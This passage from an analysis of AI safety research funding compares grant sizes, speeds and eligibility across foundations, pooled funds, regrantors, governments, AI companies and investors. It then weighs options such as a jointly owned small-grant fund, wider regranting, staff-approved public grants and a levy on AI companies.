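The GTR AI Safety Fund is closer to what an independent researcher needs. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched it in September 2026 with €50 million to give over three to seven years, or €7 million to €17 million a year. It supports individuals at any career stage and young organisations, in any country. According to Manifund, applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to reply within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call.

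The fund has not published its grant sizes. It says it is open to individuals, but there is little evidence of this yet, because the grantees that Manifund names, such as Apollo Research and Safe AI Germany, are organisations. The fund lists only four people, including Beckers. If they prefer a few large grants to hundreds of small ones, individuals will again have to compete with groups.

The AI companies' joint fund was never aimed at very small projects. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. One of them, Apollo, received a grant for tools that monitor AI agents for signs of scheming.

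The Meridian Institute, the separate nonprofit that first managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' association has managed the fund directly since then. The association plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects. It has announced no new grantees in 2026.

### What free computing leaves unpaid

Several companies give computing resources instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training AI models. The credits are for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

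Computing credits are most useful to researchers who already have a salary. Suppose a researcher needs $40,000 for six months of living expenses and $15,000 for computing. A $50,000 credit would cover the computing, but the researcher would still be $40,000 short because the remaining $35,000 of credit can't cover living expenses.

They also favour certain questions. Thinking Machines had recently released two open-weight models, and several of its suggested topics would help it release such models more safely. But it also invites studies of the worst harm a released model could do, and the company might not welcome the results.

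Nvidia's gift of computing to British researchers is much larger, at about $50 million a year. If computing made up a third of their projects' costs (a share assumed for illustration), the projects would need another $100 million a year for salaries and other costs. Unless other funders pay for staff, the gift will mostly help universities and established groups that already have them.

The Foresight Institute offers computing together with cash and office space. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* program gives strong priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. The institute's earlier *Secure AI Grant* scheme suited smaller projects better, since grants usually started at $10,000.

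### How the kinds of funder compare

Pooled funds vary widely in grant size. The Transformative AI Fund's grants start at about $10,000. Astralis Foundation mostly offered $100,000 to $2 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for work on the role of countries other than the United States and China, and promised a final decision within eight weeks. In the first half of 2026, a donor fund run by Founders Pledge made five AI safety grants of $63,000 to $500,000, all to groups.

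Investors can also commit fairly small amounts. The Safe AI Fund invests $100,000 in each startup it backs, according to the grants directory Granted AI.

This table gives typical terms. Funders don't publish how many failures they will accept, so that column is a judgement based mainly on how they choose and pay grantees.

| Kind of funder | Smallest practical grant | Speed | Can it pay individuals? | Tolerance of failure | Freedom from AI companies |
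|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large foundations | Often $200,000 | Under two weeks at best, up to three months for open calls | Yes, mainly founders | High | Staff choose, but donors may own AI shares |
| Pooled funds | $10,000 to $100,000 | Six weeks to five months | Often | High where one evaluator is enough | Varies with the donors |
| Individual regrantors | A few thousand dollars | About a week | Yes | High for small sums | Some work for AI companies |
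| Governments | About £50,000 | Two months or more | Usually through a host | Low | Good, unless companies help pay or choose |
| AI companies | Small amounts of computing | Rarely published | Computing more often than cash | Unclear | Low |
| Investors | About $100,000 | Rarely published | Only as company founders | High if a few companies succeed | Depends on customers |

Regrantors and BlueDot, which makes quick grants of a similar size, are the best match for an unknown person seeking their first few thousand dollars. Governments suit university teams with a clear plan and a payroll, and they can support abstract work that no customer would buy. Investors can fund tools that companies want. No kind of funder in the table is a natural fit for an experienced researcher who wants to keep working alone.

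### Who still falls between programmes

The published rules leave some applicants with few choices:

| Applicant | Why the larger programmes don't fit | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher who wants $80,000 for a second year | Too small for Tailwind, no employer for most public grants, and no longer changing careers | GTR, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund, joint funding rounds |
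| Researcher in India with no employer | BlueDot can't send money there, and AI Forge pays only US universities | GTR and other funds that can pay abroad |
| Foreign researcher at a US university with a $300,000 project | Can't lead an AI Forge team without permanent residence | Joint funding rounds, or a colleague who can lead |
| Three-person group that needs $300,000 to continue | Above BlueDot's limit, at the top of the Transformative AI Fund's range, and not a new organisation | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, perhaps GTR |

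The first applicant could also try BlueDot's Seed Grants, which pay $20,000 to $200,000, but only by presenting the second year as a new project. Another possibility is the Falcon Fund on Manifund's site, which mostly offers $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in about a week. The fund totals $500,000, enough to pay six people $80,000 each, and by late September 2026 it had given $140,000 to five projects.

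GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together expect to give about $22 million in 2026, which would cover 275 such salaries if they paid for nothing else. They also support organisations, newcomers and short projects, so the real number is much lower. The bigger problem for this group is that it relies on funds that are small or too new to have a track record, rather than that it lacks a programme.

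Both joint rounds take large applications, and their evaluators can approve $300,000 for the three-person group without requiring it to promise rapid growth. But the group may wait months for an answer, and it must pay three salaries in the meantime.

### A fund that large funders own together

The large AI safety funders could set up a jointly owned body for small grants, much as British banks did for smaller firms with the Industrial and Commercial Finance Corporation. The European AI & Society Fund is a partial precedent, since about 20 funders have used it to award €13.6 million since 2020. Its grants go to public interest organisations, so it is a better model for pooling money than for funding individuals. Lightcone Commons also pools money from several donors, but they decide each round whether to take part. A jointly owned fund could have its own budget for several years.

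If a funder gave $30 million a year in grants averaging $40,000, it would make 750 grants a year. If each took 20 hours, including time spent on rejected applications, the work would need seven or eight full-time staff. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $1.5 million a year. That is 5 per cent of the money granted, the same as Lightcone's standard fee.

The calculation also shows why such a fund would probably drift towards larger grants. If its grants averaged $400,000, it could give away the same $30 million in 75 grants and need less than one full-time person to examine them. A manager who wanted low overheads or was short of staff would be tempted to let the average rise. The British company also moved towards larger grants over several decades.

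A written limit of, say, $150,000 per grant would prevent this. The fund would then have to refer its most successful grantees to larger funders, which would need to agree in advance to consider them. Otherwise it would start many projects that nobody continued to fund.

Control would also be a problem, because Coefficient expects to supply more than half of the field's money in 2026 and would dominate a fund in which votes were proportional to contributions. If votes were equal, it might see little reason to pay the largest share. Having several owners could protect the fund if one lost interest, but only if they committed their money for years at a time. The British banks, for example, kept their company short of capital until it could borrow elsewhere.

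### Budgets for many small grantmakers

A foundation could reach small projects without creating a new institution by giving grant budgets to people who already know those projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund both do this. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* announced a network of talent scouts and a bounty for referring successful founders, but the announcement doesn't give the scouts budgets of their own.

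Manifund's plan to fund 35 regrantors would distribute $4 million, or 0.4 per cent of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. The money would matter less to Coefficient than the staff time. If an hour of staff time was worth $3,000 in delayed grants, as in the earlier example, and staff spent 20 hours choosing each regrantor, the selection alone would cost $2.1 million. Spending 100 hours examining Manifund and letting it choose the regrantors would cost $300,000.

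Regranting can also drift towards larger grants. A regrantor with $50,000 and 60 spare hours a year can make ten grants of $5,000 and spend six hours on each. If a good record raises that person's budget to $500,000 but their hours stay the same, $5,000 grants would mean 100 projects with 36 minutes for each. Most people would make ten grants of $50,000 instead. A foundation that wants small grants should therefore add regrantors and keep their budgets small, even though giving the best ones more money looks sensible.

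Regrantors may also overlook people they don't know, so choosing regrantors in places where the field has few contacts would help more than choosing another 20 in Berkeley. It wouldn't make researchers less dependent on one donor, though, because a single decision at Coefficient could end the budgets of 35 grantmakers spending its money.

### Public grants decided by staff

The closest precedent for this option is the National Science Foundation's old scheme, which let programme officers approve small grants without outside review. The Alignment Project could easily try something similar. Its 41 unsuccessful finalists had already worked on their plans with a Research Sponsor, so the institute knew far more about them than about ordinary applicants.

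Giving each of the 41 a £30,000 starter grant would have cost £1.2 million, under 5 per cent of the fund. Limiting the grants to those whose sponsor would give a reason in writing would have cost less. It would also have let sponsors' knowledge influence funding decisions while keeping the main panel independent. The institute would have to pay in advance and accept a short report, since monthly claims and milestone reviews would cancel out much of the benefit of a £30,000 grant.

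Officials might not use this freedom even if they have it. The American officers spent only a small part of what the rules allowed. Officials can expect awkward questions if they back a project that fails, but few people will notice if they turn down a good one. A scheme could counter this by setting aside a fixed sum for staff to spend each year and judging the grants as a group.

Public money also depends on politics. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues that political support for Britain's AI safety institutions has weakened under the current government. The charity was explaining a grant to help defend those institutions, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But the missing second round shows that public plans can change within months.

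### A levy on AI companies

Governments could require AI companies to fund independent research through a body that the companies don't control. In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary donations with a compulsory levy, part of which pays for research on gambling.

If AI companies had $100 billion in combined revenue (a round figure for illustration), a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million a year. That is three times what the four funders aimed mainly at individuals and young projects expect to give in 2026. Collecting the levy from a few large companies should be cheap. Examining small grants would be expensive, and would cost the body distributing the levy about as much as a jointly owned fund.

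The levy's main advantage over gifts such as OpenAI's is that a company couldn't stop paying because it disliked a report. Companies could still try to influence who sits on the board or which subjects count as safety research. They might also stop their voluntary gifts once the law made them pay. The levy's income would fall in an AI crash, though a reserve of two or three years' funding would cover part of the shortfall.

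Money from a levy could miss small projects as easily as money from any other source. A new public body with $100 million to spend in its first year would find it easiest to give $1 million each to 100 university teams. If it reserved a tenth of the money for grants below $100,000, it could fund 250 projects at an average of $40,000. The law or the body's charter would need to set that share before the first round of grants, because staff under pressure to spend would have little reason to reserve the money later.

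A levy needs legislation, and a jointly owned fund needs agreement among donors with different priorities. Wider regranting could start much sooner and would also test how large the gap is. If 35 regrantors with $4 million struggled to find good projects that other funders had missed, a permanent fund making 750 grants a year would be far too big.
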